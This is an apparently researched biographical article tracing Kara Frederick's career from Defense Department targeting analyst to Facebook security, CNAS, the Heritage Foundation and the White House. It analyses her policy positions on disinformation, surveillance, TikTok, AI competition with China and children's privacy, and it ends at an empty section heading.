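# Kara Frederick's career in intelligence, at Facebook, in think tanks and at the White House

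## Counterterrorism analyst at the Defense Department and Facebook

Kara Frederick is an American technology policy specialist who joined the White House staff in January 2025. She began her career as a counterterrorism analyst, gathering and assessing information about terrorist groups for the U.S. Defense Department and then for Facebook (now Meta). She then worked at Washington think tanks, first at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on defense and foreign policy, and later at the conservative Heritage Foundation, where she directed the Tech Policy Center.

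### Timeline

Dated documents cover Frederick's later career well but her early career poorly. ProPublica's *Kara Frederick*, a web copy of the financial disclosure she filed when she entered the White House, lists her at Heritage from May 2021 to January 2025. In her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *How Corporations and Big Tech Leave Our Data Exposed to Criminals*, Frederick (2019) gave her title as CNAS fellow. Virginia Sports' *Free Kicks With Kara Frederick* (2006), a lighthearted questionnaire for members of the University of Virginia women's soccer team, dates from her student years. Most of the other dates below are estimates.

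| Date | Post or event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Senior at the University of Virginia | Documented: Virginia Sports |
| About 2007 | Bachelor's degree | Inferred from her senior year |
| 2007 to 2010 at the latest | Master's degree, King's College London | Inferred: she went from graduate school into defense work |
| Between 2008 and mid-2010 | Starts at the Defense Department | Inferred by counting back six years from Facebook |
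| Until about 2016 | Analyst for a Naval Special Warfare command | Inferred: her last job before Facebook |
| By about June 2016 | Joins Facebook | Inferred from a retirement plan entry in the disclosure |
| By November 5, 2019 | Fellow at CNAS | Documented: Frederick's Senate testimony |
| May 2021 | Joins Heritage | Documented: ProPublica |
| January 2025 | Joins the White House staff | Documented: ProPublica |

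The estimates for Frederick's years at the Defense Department depend on the June 2016 date. Federal officials must list the retirement plans they keep from former employers, and Frederick listed a Meta 401(k), a workplace retirement account, with the date June 1, 2016. That could be the month Facebook hired her or the month she entered the plan. Her two Heritage plans suggest the latter, because one is dated May 2021, the month she started there, but the other is dated June 2024, three years into the job. If the dates mark entry into a plan, she could have joined Facebook some time before June 2016 but is unlikely to have joined later.

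The disclosure is less reliable for titles than for employers. It lists Frederick as "Director of Tech Policy Center" for her whole time at Heritage, but in December 2021 she introduced herself to a House subcommittee as a research fellow (Frederick, 2021, *Holding Big Tech Accountable*).

### Education and the standard biography

Frederick holds a BA in foreign affairs and history from the University of Virginia and an MA in war studies from King's College London, according to her biography at the National Security Institute, a center at George Mason University's law school. War studies at King's covers armed conflict, its history and its politics. The soccer page, which Virginia's athletics department published years before she had a professional résumé, independently supports her attendance there but does not establish that she earned the degree. The only evidence for her MA is her own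 word, though she has had little reason to invent the degree and King's could easily contradict her.

Almost everything published about Frederick's jobs before CNAS comes from a single paragraph. The National Security Institute prints it, and The Pearson Institute's *Kara Frederick* and American Moment's podcast page *Former Fed Fights Big Tech (ft. Kara Frederick)* also print it with small changes. According to all three versions, she "helped create and lead" a counterterrorism program at Facebook, led a regional team in Menlo Park, and before that was a senior intelligence analyst for the Navy. The Pearson Institute mentions that she played Division I soccer, the top level of American college sport, and American Moment omits her six years at the Defense Department.

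Institutions usually base such biographies on what the person sends them, so the three copies of the paragraph are worth about as much as one account from Frederick herself. Peliplat's *Kara Frederick*, an undated repost on an entertainment site, describes her as a CNAS fellow and already has the same wording about Facebook, so she did not adopt that wording for her later role as a critic of the company.

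In a podcast interview, *Instagram Knows It Makes Users ‘Feel Worse About Themselves,’ but Does ‘Nothing’* (Allen, 2021), Frederick explained at some length how she had come to work on technology. The podcast belonged to The Daily Signal, whose parent organization was Heritage, her employer at the time. Allen was friendly and did not test her answers, but they are much more specific than the biography and agree with it on nearly every point.

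### The Defense Department

The biography lists Frederick's first employer as the "Department of Defense". She told Allen that she joined the department's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) after graduate school. She said the CIA writes for the president, while the DIA writes for the "war fighter", meaning commanders and the forces under them. She had been drawn to the Marine Corps, but nothing in her account suggests that she served in uniform, so she was most likely a civilian employee, even when she deployed.

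At the DIA, Frederick was a target developer. Analysts in this job start with fragments, such as a name, a phone number, an intercepted call, an informant's report or papers from a raid, and try to establish who a person is, whom he answers to, where he stays and how he moves. They put the identification and the evidence for it in a file, often with a judgment about how losing him would affect the group. A commander then decides whether to capture him, strike or keep watching. Counterterrorism analysts also write broader assessments of a group's leaders, money and intentions, and brief officials in person. None of Frederick's reports from these years is public, so outsiders can't tell how well she did the job or which operations she worked on.

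Her work with the National Security Agency (NSA) seems to have been the turning point. The NSA, which is also part of the Defense Department, collects signals intelligence, meaning calls, messages and other electronic traffic. Frederick preferred human intelligence, which comes from people, and thought of herself as a bit of a Luddite. She told her boss that she would quit over the assignment. She went anyway, spent a year at the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and returned for a second rotation, for two years in all. She changed her mind because an analyst at a computer could see the effect of her work on the battlefield.

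The biography describes her as a "liaison" to the NSA and does not mention rotations. A liaison passes requests and answers between agencies. A DIA analyst on temporary assignment at Fort Meade would do a lot of that, so both descriptions probably refer to the same two years.

She also briefed the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations/Low-Intensity Conflict, the Pentagon civilian who oversees policy for special operations forces such as the Navy SEALs and the Army's Special Forces. "Low-intensity conflict" is an older term for fighting below the level of conventional war, including insurgency and terrorism. A briefer selects the intelligence an official needs, presents it and takes questions. The biography does not name the assistant secretary or indicate whether Frederick gave these briefings regularly or only a few times, which makes it hard to judge how senior she was.

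Frederick says her NSA work led to three deployments to Afghanistan in support of special operations forces. She told Allen she was "the nerd plugging away in the closet in the back" while other people carried out the operations she had helped to organize. She also told the House subcommittee in December 2021 that she had served three tours, in remarks that appear in The Heritage Foundation's *Heritage's Kara Frederick Testifies Before Congress on Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021). The years and units are not public.

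Frederick's last defense job was as a senior intelligence analyst for a command in Naval Special Warfare, the part of the Navy that contains the SEAL teams. Analysts there work directly for the units that carry out the missions. She called herself a "targeter", so the work was apparently close to what she had done at the DIA, but for a smaller organization that, as she remembered it, had all the resources it needed. In the interview she also referred to it as a "naval special-warfare development group". Naval Special Warfare Development Group is the official name of SEAL Team Six. She may have meant that unit, but she immediately went on to call it "a smaller command", and her biography is no more specific.

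It is also unclear whether the six years at the Defense Department include the Navy job. The biography lists the two separately, although the Navy is part of the department. If they do not, she must have started at the DIA well before 2010, soon after finishing her studies.

No outside source appears to confirm any of these defense posts. This is weak evidence against her account because intelligence agencies and special operations units rarely discuss individual analysts, and most people who held similar jobs could not prove it from public documents either. The outline of her account is plausible, and she has repeated it consistently, including to Congress. Her own statements are the only evidence of her rank and influence in those jobs.

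### Facebook

Frederick came to Facebook through a former colleague who had gone to work there. She told Allen that the colleague said the company needed people who could do social network analysis, which means mapping who is connected to whom, and who could study how terrorists behave online. The work suited a targeter, who spends much of her time working out a network from the traces its members leave. Frederick turned the offer down at first because she liked the Navy job.

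She gave the House subcommittee a different reason for joining Facebook. She said she had believed in the company's mission, "the democratization of information", and had been wrong. Both explanations may be true, but this one suited a hearing on Facebook's failings better than the account in which a friend overcame her reluctance to join.

Facebook did two kinds of work on terrorism, and the distinction helps explain Frederick's role there. One was content moderation, in which policy staff wrote the rules on what users could post, software flagged likely violations, and reviewers decided what to remove. Monika Bickert told a House committee that she led Facebook's efforts on product policy and counterterrorism (*Testimony of Monika Bickert*, 2019). Brian Fishman managed the company's global counterterrorism policy, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, which interviewed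 him. The team that identified and removed terrorist content had more than 200 people, according to the Paris Peace Forum.

A corporate security department, by contrast, protects the company's own employees, offices, data centers and traveling executives. Its intelligence analysts follow the news, public posts and local reporting, and warn managers about dangers such as a threat against an office or an attack in a city where staff are staying. Oil companies and banks also have such teams.

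Frederick worked on the security side of Facebook. Her biography places the counterterrorism program in "Global Security", the name she also used for the department when speaking to Allen and, two months later, to Blair (2021) in *Welcome to Mark Zuckerberg’s New Dystopia*. She told Allen that her job was to examine threats that had first appeared online against Facebook's sites around the world, and to find good publicly available information that would improve the company's "platform-based reactions".

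That second task partly overlaps with moderation. An analyst who learns from open sources that a terrorist group has started a new propaganda outlet can tell the people who remove the group's accounts, and so influence a removal she did not order. Frederick may well have done this kind of work, but neither her biography nor these two interviews describe her writing content rules or ruling on individual posts. This limits how much her time at Facebook can support her later attacks on its moderation of political speech, which she made as a former employee.

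Her other Facebook title was team lead of the Regional Intelligence Team at the company's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. The name suggests ordinary corporate security work, with each analyst monitoring part of the world for events that could affect staff or buildings. She did not describe this job to Allen. It is unclear how many people she led, or whether the team covered the region around headquarters or was only based there and covered other regions.

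It is harder to tell how much of the counterterrorism program was her doing. The biography says she helped create and lead it. She told Allen that she "helped create" the team but did not mention leading it. Blair introduced her as a "member" of the program, and Fox Business' *Social media companies are ‘purposefully poisoning’ children with addictive content* called her a "former Facebook analyst". The Heritage Foundation's *ICYMI* calls her a "former Facebook team lead", which fits the Menlo Park job. These descriptions are compatible, since an early member of a small team can fairly say that she helped create and lead it. But "helped" could describe either a co-founder or a fifth hire.

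Neither Facebook nor any named colleague appears to have publicly described her role. Press coverage does not describe it either; The Washington Times (2021) referred to the witnesses at the December 2021 hearing as two former Facebook workers. The firmest evidence is the retirement account. A company's 401(k) is for its own employees, so the entry makes it very likely that Facebook employed her directly rather than using her as an outside contractor, though it does not show what she did there.

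Frederick was already describing her path from Afghanistan to Facebook before she joined Heritage. In a February 2020 podcast interview for the think tank CNAS, *Countering Terrorists From Afghanistan to Cyberspace* (2020), she and Ilan Goldenberg discussed how terrorists had used digital technology and how governments and companies had responded. In its summary, CNAS describes her as working on "security issues at Facebook", which is consistent with the corporate security role, and does not mention her founding or leading anything.

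She left Facebook between mid-2016 and November 2019. She told Allen she left because nobody had yet set the rules for many new technologies, and the people with the best answers were in Washington. She said many of her colleagues in Silicon Valley disagreed. She went back east to work on technology policy at CNAS.

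## Fellow at the Center for a New American Security

Frederick was at CNAS by October 2018. Its Technology and National Security Program, where she worked, studies how technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) affect military power and competition between states. Researchers there publish reports and articles, speak to the press and testify to Congress.

### Dates and titles

In the earliest dated record of Frederick at CNAS, the author's note to her article *How to Defend Against Foreign Influence Campaigns* (2018) on the national security website War on the Rocks describes her as a "researcher". By August 19, 2019, she was an associate fellow, according to *Counterterrorism Lessons for the Digital Disinformation Fight* (2019), a CNAS notice of a television interview. CNAS's *ISIS turns to teen-friendly social media sites to spread propaganda* (2019), dated October 23, listed her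 as a fellow, a title she kept until she moved to Heritage in May 2021.

Frederick was also a lecturer on technology and international affairs at George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs, according to the biography in her CNAS report *Democracy by Design* (2020). The biography gives no dates for the post, so it is certain only that she held it in December 2020.

In the War on the Rocks article, Frederick wrote that she had been a counterterrorism analyst from 2010 to 2016 and had worked under British, German and Australian commands on different deployments to Afghanistan between 2010 and 2014. The six years at the Defense Department in her biography therefore include the Navy job. She also wrote that she had led an intelligence team at Facebook. She must have left the company by October 2018, after less than three years.

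### Counterterrorism lessons for disinformation

In the same article, Frederick argued that the United States could use much of what it had learned from fighting terrorism to counter influence operations, in which a foreign government organizes information to confuse or mislead the public. She expanded the argument into a CNAS report, *The New War of Ideas*, published on June 3, 2019. The report starts from the size of the counterterrorism effort after September 11, 2001. The United States spent about $2.8 trillion on the war on terrorism between 2002 and 2017 and set up new bodies to pool intelligence. From about 2015, social media companies also organized against terrorists.

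Frederick made five recommendations:

1. Technology companies should reserve a share of their engineering capacity for software that identifies state-sponsored influence campaigns.
2. Companies should fund a permanent consortium on disinformation, modeled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. It would work toward common standards for what counts as disinformation.
3. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, should create small teams in which company and government analysts work side by side.
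4. The executive branch should give U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, wider authority for offensive cyber operations that impose costs on adversaries. It should not authorize offensive influence operations in foreign countries.
5. The United States should exchange lessons with democratic allies and pass the results to Cyber Command.

Frederick based the joint teams on her experience in Afghanistan. She recalled that analysts there sat in the same room as the commanders who acted on their assessments, which saved time and let people from different agencies trade methods informally. She wanted company analysts to join the teams, voluntarily, because companies now controlled the space where the fight took place.

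Frederick cited Twitter's record to support her case for automation. Software flagged 93 percent of the accounts that Twitter suspended for promoting terrorism in late 2017, and Twitter took down 74 percent of those before they had posted anything. She noted that nobody had published figures for the accounts Twitter missed, so the numbers are better evidence of how quickly Twitter acted than of what share of such accounts it caught.

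It is doubtful that this method would work as well against disinformation. A company can store a digital fingerprint of a beheading video and block copies of it. But a Russian operative posing as a Texan may post opinions that plenty of real Texans hold, so the company can't rely on the content and has to detect the fake account. Frederick saw part of the problem. She suggested software to detect bots and track trolls, and she conceded that disinformation works on a divided public in a way that most terrorist propaganda does not. But her consortium would still have had to decide what counts as disinformation, and she later attacked these companies for making similar judgments.

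The fourth recommendation depends on distinguishing two kinds of attack. In an offensive cyber operation, the military breaks into an adversary's systems to disrupt them. Frederick's example was Operation Glowing Symphony, which temporarily disrupted Islamic State propagandists online. In an influence operation, a government tries to change what people in another country believe, as she accused Russia of doing.

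It is less clear how often she wanted the United States to launch cyberattacks. In 2018 she favored "continuous engagement", meaning steady pressure that forces adversaries to spend their resources on defense, which requires regular attacks. But in August 2019, according to CNAS's one-sentence summary, she told Government Matters, a television program about the federal government, that the country should strengthen its offensive capabilities "but not necessarily use them". The obvious rationale is deterrence, since a country that can retaliate may not have to. Deterrence is difficult with cyberattacks because an adversary who learns how one works can often fix the vulnerability it exploits. The report is a safer guide to her view than the brief summary. It argued that Cyber Command should have standing permission to attack, which is compatible with holding back most of the time.

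### Facebook's policing of content

Frederick was already appearing on Fox News while at CNAS. In May 2019 she discussed Facebook's content policing on Fox and Friends (CNAS's *Breaking down Facebook's attempt to silence hate speech*). In October 2019 she spoke about Islamic State propaganda on TikTok and the difficulty of moderating it, and in September 2020 about Facebook's ban on new political advertisements in the week before the election (CNAS's *Facebook to ban new political ads*). CNAS's one-line notices give the topics of these appearances but not her opinions about Facebook.

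In 2018 Frederick wrote approvingly of steps Facebook and Google had taken against disinformation, including lowering the rank of material that outside fact-checkers had rated false. She took Twitter's suspension of 70 million accounts in two months as a sign of commitment, but added that there was "much more to be done".

This does not flatly contradict her later position, because she focused on terrorists and foreign governments and barely discussed what companies should do about Americans' political posts. Still, fact-checkers' ratings affected Americans' posts as well as Russian ones, and she did not object to that.

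### Surveillance, TikTok and the Senate

Frederick's other main subject was what her biographies call "high-tech illiberalism", the use of digital technology to control people and suppress freedoms. She probably did not coin the phrase, since CNAS ran a center-wide initiative called Countering High-Tech Illiberalism. Her reports were part of that initiative's Digital Freedom Initiative, which drew on a forum of former officials, academics, civil society groups and company representatives, including some from the major technology firms.

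She first took up the theme at length in *The Autocrat's New Tool Kit* (2019), a Wall Street Journal article written with Richard Fontaine, who later became CNAS's chief executive. The article described how Chinese authorities were using big data to pick out "deviant" behavior among Muslims in Xinjiang, and how Egypt planned a new capital with cameras and sensors everywhere. A month later, Gerard Baker, a columnist at the same newspaper, cited the article as documenting governments' use of AI to silence dissent, and Democracy Digest reprinted the passage.

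On November 5, 2019, Frederick testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Terrorism, chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and critic of technology companies. She mainly argued that Americans face "systemic risk" when they use platforms from countries without independent courts or a free press, because a company there cannot refuse its government. Her main example was TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. A 2017 Chinese law obliges organizations to cooperate with state intelligence work. TikTok said that it stored Americans' data in the United States, but Frederick pointed out that an earlier privacy policy had allowed it to share data with affiliates in China.

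Frederick urged senators to take precautions over TikTok because of what the law allowed Beijing to demand. Her argument did not depend on whether the Chinese government had already obtained any American's data through the app. She did not show that it had, so senators could not judge from her argument how much harm had already occurred.

Frederick made four proposals. Congress should require federal agencies to jointly review imported communications technology, using criteria such as the rule of law in the supplier's country. Congress should also protect personal data by law, with special treatment for biometric data such as faces and fingerprints. American companies should adopt rules for dealing with authoritarian governments and report on them to Congress, and companies or individuals that abused the technology could face sanctions and trade restrictions. The United States should also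 pay for the security of its digital infrastructure at the start instead of repairing it later. Frederick discussed AI only briefly, warning that machine learning would help hostile actors turn stolen or purchased data into useful insights, and that China was exporting AI surveillance systems along with the laws that govern their use.

Much of this came from a paper she had written for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a national cyber strategy. In her next report, she urged Congress to adopt the commission's proposal for a national privacy law.

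### *The Razor’s Edge* and *Democracy by Design*

CNAS's *The Razor's Edge*, published on September 3, 2020, six months into the COVID-19 pandemic, is Frederick's fullest treatment of surveillance. She divided surveillance technology into three layers. Sensors such as cameras and phones collect data, networks carry it, and processing turns it into something officials can use. AI matters mostly in processing. A police force with thousands of cameras used to need people to watch the footage, but software can search it for a face or match a recorded voice to an identity file. Surveillance therefore becomes cheaper as it grows, and the pandemic gave governments a reason to expand it.

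Frederick sorted countries into three groups:

- **Authoritarian states**, led by China, use surveillance for political control and sell it abroad. She cited a Carnegie Endowment estimate that China exports AI surveillance technology to more than 60 countries.
- **"Swing states"** such as India, Brazil and Turkey mix democratic and illiberal practice. India made government workers install a contact-tracing app, but after public complaints it announced that it would publish the app's source code.
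- **Democracies** also expand surveillance, but courts, legislatures, the press and campaigners can restrain them. Several American cities had banned their own police from using facial recognition.

She acknowledged that China's surveillance had gaps. Its databases often could not communicate with one another, and most of its cameras lacked facial recognition. But she argued that these gaps gave citizens little protection, because people who cannot tell which cameras work have to behave as if they all do.

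Some of her numbers are less reliable. She put China at around 200 million cameras for 1.34 billion people, or one camera for every 6.7 people, but later in the report at one for every 4.1. Her striking comparison with the United States, which she put at one for every 4.6, uses the second figure. The estimates came from different sources and probably measured different things. Her argument still holds because it is more about who can challenge the cameras than how many there are.

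She recommended that the United States agree on principles for surveillance with other democracies, especially the swing states; pass a national privacy law; give American companies a scorecard of the risks of selling surveillance technology to particular governments; and fund technology that protects privacy. Such technology includes differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that patterns in a group stay visible while individuals are hard to identify, and federated learning, which trains an AI model on many people's devices without collecting their raw data in one place. The Quadrivium Foundation, a private funder, supported the work.

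CNAS's *Democracy by Design*, published on December 15, 2020, was tougher on companies than the September scorecard, which they could choose to consult. It recommended steps to make human rights checks on the end use of exported technology legally binding, and recommended that universities review research partnerships with authoritarian countries. Frederick also wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, to enforce a federal privacy law.

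The December report contains her most specific advice on AI from these years. She recommended that companies develop guidance for releasing new, easily abused technologies, and cited OpenAI's release of GPT-2 as an example to follow. OpenAI had published the text-generating system in stages during 2019, starting with smaller versions, while it watched for misuse. Frederick proposed this as a commercial norm and did not ask for a law. Such a norm is easy to adopt, but it works only if every capable developer, including those in China, chooses to wait.

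### Big Tech and national security

Frederick was one of dozens of experts surveyed by the magazine Foreign Affairs for *Does Big Tech Hurt U.S. National Security?*, published in April 2021. CNAS lists the survey under her name, which makes it look like an article by her. Participants had to agree or disagree that "Breaking up big tech companies would strengthen U.S. national security" and rate their confidence. Prado (2021) reported in *How does big tech impact U.S. national security?* that a plurality took a neutral position. Tarun Wadhwa of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, disagreed with the statement because he thought the large companies had the talent, computing power and data to deal with sophisticated online adversaries.

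The listing does not indicate Frederick's answer. Her position was clear by October 2022, when the Heritage report *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022) dismissed the companies' security arguments against antitrust reform as self-serving.

### Work published as she left

Three pieces that CNAS lists appeared during or after her move to Heritage. The first, again with Fontaine, ran in The Wall Street Journal in early May 2021. In *Democracy's Digital Defenses*, Frederick and Fontaine (2021) argued that democracies could turn commercial privacy tools against authoritarian governments. Protesters whose government has cut off the internet can use Bridgefy, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. People can flood their browsing records with fake activity to prevent anyone from building a reliable profile of them. Frederick and Fontaine also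 expected software that detects bots and forged videos to be a "first line of defense" against foreign deception, though they wrote before convincing AI video generators became widely available.

The article gives American technology companies a leading role. Because much of the world uses products they design, it says they should build in privacy from the start and consider how a repressive government might misuse each new application. It treats the companies as potential allies that need to change their habits.

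In July 2021 Fontaine and Frederick applied the argument to Cuba, where the government had cut internet access after protesters used mobile phones to organize and to broadcast their marches. CNAS's *Cuba Needs a Free Internet* (2021), an extract from their Foreign Policy article, describes earlier American help for dissidents, including more than $125 million that the State Department had spent on internet freedom projects by 2019. They expected future efforts to be more decentralized. They also acknowledged that the same technology serves "tyrants and would-be democrats alike", a more guarded view than the faith in open information that Frederick says first drew her to Facebook.

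The last piece, CNAS's *The Future of the Digital Order*, is much weaker evidence of her personal views. It lists ten authors alphabetically and came out in November 2021, six months after she left. A footnote cites an August 2020 conversation with one of the authors, so the research began while she was still at CNAS. The report compares China, Russia and the Middle East, and concludes that China was doing most to shape an illiberal digital order, but that other autocrats might find Russia's less sophisticated methods easier to copy.

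Several of the joint recommendations closely match Frederick's earlier ones, including a national privacy law, regular government consultations with technology companies and funding for privacy-preserving research. She may have contributed those passages, though other CNAS researchers held similar views. Her own reports contain nothing like the joint advice on AI chips. That advice was for the Commerce Department to weigh broad export controls on the chips, which could push China to make its own, against narrower controls on particular users and on chipmaking equipment.

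## The Heritage Foundation and the White House

At Heritage, Frederick kept writing about China's use of technology and also took up the power of American technology companies over Americans. The Heritage Foundation (2021) announced on April 15, 2021 that it had hired her and Dustin Carmack, a former chief of staff to the director of national intelligence. They would expand its Center for Technology Policy in response to threats ranging from "Big Tech censorship" to Chinese cyber aggression. Her work at CNAS had prepared her well to address the Chinese threat, but she had written almost nothing about censorship by American companies.

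### Titles and fellowships

Heritage hired Frederick as a research fellow under Lora Ries, the center's director. In its announcement, Heritage said she had "led counterterrorism programs at Facebook", a stronger claim than the one in her own biography. An undated author page at The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, also lists her as a research fellow.

The earliest dated source that calls her director is America's Future's *Tech Policy with Kara Frederick* (2022), a notice for an online event on May 24, 2022. She was still a research fellow in December 2021, so Heritage probably promoted her in early 2022, although her disclosure gives an earlier date.

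She was also affiliated with the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University's law school. The institute's *Kara Frederick in the News* calls her an NSI fellow in items from 2022 and 2023, and a visiting fellow of its Cyber and Tech Center in items from 2024. Her disclosure does not list George Mason among her outside positions, although the form covers both paid and unpaid jobs, so the fellowships were probably affiliations she held alongside her Heritage job.

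As director, she did much of her work on television. More than half of the 2024 items on the institute's list come from Fox News or Fox Business.

### *TikTok Generation*

Heritage was already campaigning against TikTok when Frederick arrived. Klon Kitchen, the center's first director, had testified about the app to the same Senate subcommittee that heard Frederick in 2019. The Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Tech Expert Exposes TikTok’s China Ties on ‘60 Minutes’* quotes Kitchen comparing the app to 100 million Chinese sensors spread around the United States.

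Frederick (2023) called for a complete ban on TikTok in *TikTok Generation*. Heritage published the report on March 22, the day before TikTok's chief executive appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Mitchell (2023) reported in *TikTok Threatens America's Social Fabric, Tech Policy Expert Says* that Frederick had discussed the report that week with Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, on his podcast.

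In 2019 Frederick had relied on what Chinese law allowed the government to demand, but by 2023 she could also cite the actions of employees at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. BuzzFeed News had obtained recordings of 80 internal meetings, which indicated that engineers in China had repeatedly opened Americans' private data over at least four months. ByteDance had also admitted that employees used the app to try to track at least two American journalists, probably to find out who was leaking to them.

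This is good evidence that TikTok did not keep Americans' data away from staff in China. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese government, because Frederick did not show that anyone had passed the data to an official. Her case was an inference from the government's 1 percent stake and board seat in ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary. She thought it "naive" to suppose that Beijing had not used its influence.

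The part of the report closest to her intelligence work is about combining datasets. Hackers linked to the Chinese state had stolen U.S. government personnel files, health insurance records, credit records and hotel bookings. Frederick argued that TikTok could fill gaps in these records with data on users' locations, contacts and habits. An analyst could then work out where an official stays, who travels with him and whether he has debts or an illness that would make him vulnerable to blackmail. The method is realistic, but the report does not show that China had used TikTok data in this way.

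She also feared manipulation of what Americans see. Former ByteDance employees had alleged that the company promoted pro-China stories to Americans through TopBuzz, an earlier news app, and TikTok staff could pick videos to go viral, a practice called "heating".

Frederick wanted Congress to make a ban possible by changing the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president impose sanctions in response to foreign threats. The law's Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" such as films and photographs, and a federal judge had relied partly on it to block Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok. Frederick proposed limiting the exemption to material reasonably free of "malign state actor links and influence". A test that broad could also exclude foreign newspapers and broadcasters, which the exemption exists to protect.

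For later apps, she proposed that agencies assess each foreign-owned platform against four criteria:

| Criterion | Likely consequence of a high-risk finding |
|---|---|
| Size, growth and target audience in the United States | None directly, but it informs the other judgments |
| Security against hacking | Review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can recommend blocking a deal |
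| Data collection, algorithms and censorship | IEEPA sanctions |
| Home government's surveillance, human rights record and governance | CFIUS review and restrictions under the Leahy Law |

She called the framework "country-neutral", although the last criterion would count heavily against any platform from China, Russia or Iran. The Leahy Law is also an odd choice here, because it bars American aid to foreign security forces that commit gross human rights violations.

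The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had made the opposing case a week earlier in *The Government Hasn't Justified a TikTok Ban* (2023). It argued that a ban would restrict Americans' speech and that the government had not produced the evidence to justify one. It preferred a privacy law covering every company, since China can get Americans' data from many sources besides TikTok. The record of the March 2023 hearing contains both Frederick's report and this article, which Democrats on the committee submitted.

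Frederick partly agreed, writing that a ban would not be enough because other apps and trackers send data to TikTok even about people who have never installed it. She asked Congress for a national data protection law as well. The main disagreement was over whether the government should have to prove harm before closing a platform that millions of Americans use to speak.

Congress and the courts took positions closer to hers. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law barring TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business. Heritage publicly supported the measure and quoted Frederick in favor of it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. The justices relied on the danger of data collection and accepted the government's prediction of what China might do, without requiring proof that it had already done so.

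### AI and China

President Biden had said that the United States would work with its competitors to use AI for good. Frederick and Jake Denton, a research associate at her center, replied in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI* (2023) that cooperating with China would let its Communist Party "write the rules of the road".

They gave two main reasons. The first was China's use of AI for repression, both in Xinjiang and through exports. They counted 296 Chinese surveillance relationships in 96 countries, including one in Ecuador, where Huawei helped build a network of more than 4,000 cameras. The second reason was that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" directs commercial technology toward its armed forces, so an American company that shares research with a Chinese partner may be helping to build weapons.

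In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), published the same week, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued instead that the United States and China had to work together on limits for AI because both would suffer from a catastrophe. They drew on the history of nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union. That history weakens Frederick and Denton's assumption that cooperation might require "a common vision", because Washington and Moscow agreed on limits without one. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which required no sharing of technology. The military argument is a much stronger objection to joint research than to agreements of this kind.

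Frederick and Denton proposed that the United States be more active in the bodies that set international technical standards, where China had been gaining influence. They also proposed that companies open-source parts of their AI systems so that outsiders could find and fix possible misuse, and that Congress promote explainable AI, methods that help people understand how a system reached its output.

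Open-sourcing is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, because anyone, including the Chinese military, can download an open model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open model, Llama. Frederick and Denton argued that early American releases could become the world's standard before Chinese products did. A government would have to weigh that commercial benefit against the military risk they had just described.

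The 2023 article, which Frederick co-wrote, cited OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 to recommend openness. She had earlier cited the same release at CNAS to recommend caution. A staged release involves both, but the article does not discuss when a company should hold back.

Frederick and Denton asked only that Congress promote methods for explainable AI. A strict requirement would have ruled out most of the leading systems, because researchers can trace some of what happens inside a large language model but still cannot fully explain how it produces an answer.

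She presented a similar program as a commercial opportunity in an interview with James Poulos of Blaze Media. If the United States and its allies built privacy and openness into their products, she said, "that is our strategic advantage". Headlines from early 2024 suggest that she also favored some regulation at home. According to one, from Fox News in January, she held both AI companies and Congress responsible for tightening rules on deepfakes, or realistic forged images and recordings.

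### Privacy and children

Five of the ten latest items on Heritage's staff page for Frederick are about children and social media. She testified about that subject and data privacy before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on April 17, 2024. Ten days earlier, the Republican chair of the full committee and the Democratic chair of its Senate counterpart had released a draft of a comprehensive privacy law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024).

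Frederick argued that companies that earn money from personal data have reason to recruit children, skip age checks and treat fines as a cost of business. She said a national data protection law would make this less profitable and would protect adults too. In *Testimony of Samir C. Jain*, Jain (2024) also urged Congress to pass a federal privacy law. He testified on behalf of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that rarely sides with Heritage.

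Age checks complicate the argument because a rule meant to protect children can lead a company to collect more data about everyone. To establish that a user is 16, the company may need an identity document or a face scan. Frederick mentioned privacy-enhancing technologies in the same sentence as age verification, and these can reduce the problem by confirming a user's age without revealing their name.

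The main objection to the bill was that it would override state laws. The committee's *The American Privacy Rights Act Puts People in Control of Their Data* promised to end "the patchwork of state laws", but California's privacy regulator opposed the bill because some of those laws were stronger. SIFMA's *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans’ Data Privacy Rights* (2024), a summary by a securities industry association, describes another dispute, over whether individuals should be able to sue companies. Heritage applauded the bill in June 2024, but House Republican leaders opposed it. The committee canceled its vote that month, and the bill went no further.

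Frederick's claims about harm to children were less careful than her case for privacy. In the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Expert Testifies Before House Committee Regarding Data Privacy* (2024), she said research was starting to establish a causal link between social media and harm to young people. She cited a January 2023 study by University of North Carolina neuroscientists and concluded that habitual use "is rewiring the brains of kids as young as 12".

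The study does not support this conclusion. The neuroscientists scanned 169 middle-school students three times over about three years and found that those who checked social media most often became more sensitive to social rewards and punishments. They did not assign anyone to use social media more or less, so existing differences in brain development may have led some children to check more often. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, had written in Nature a few weeks before the hearing that science did not support the claim that technology was rewiring children's brains and causing an epidemic of mental illness. Frederick's privacy proposal does not depend on the study, because a parent can object to a company tracking a 12-year-old whether or not the tracking affects the child's brain.

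### Government pressure on platforms

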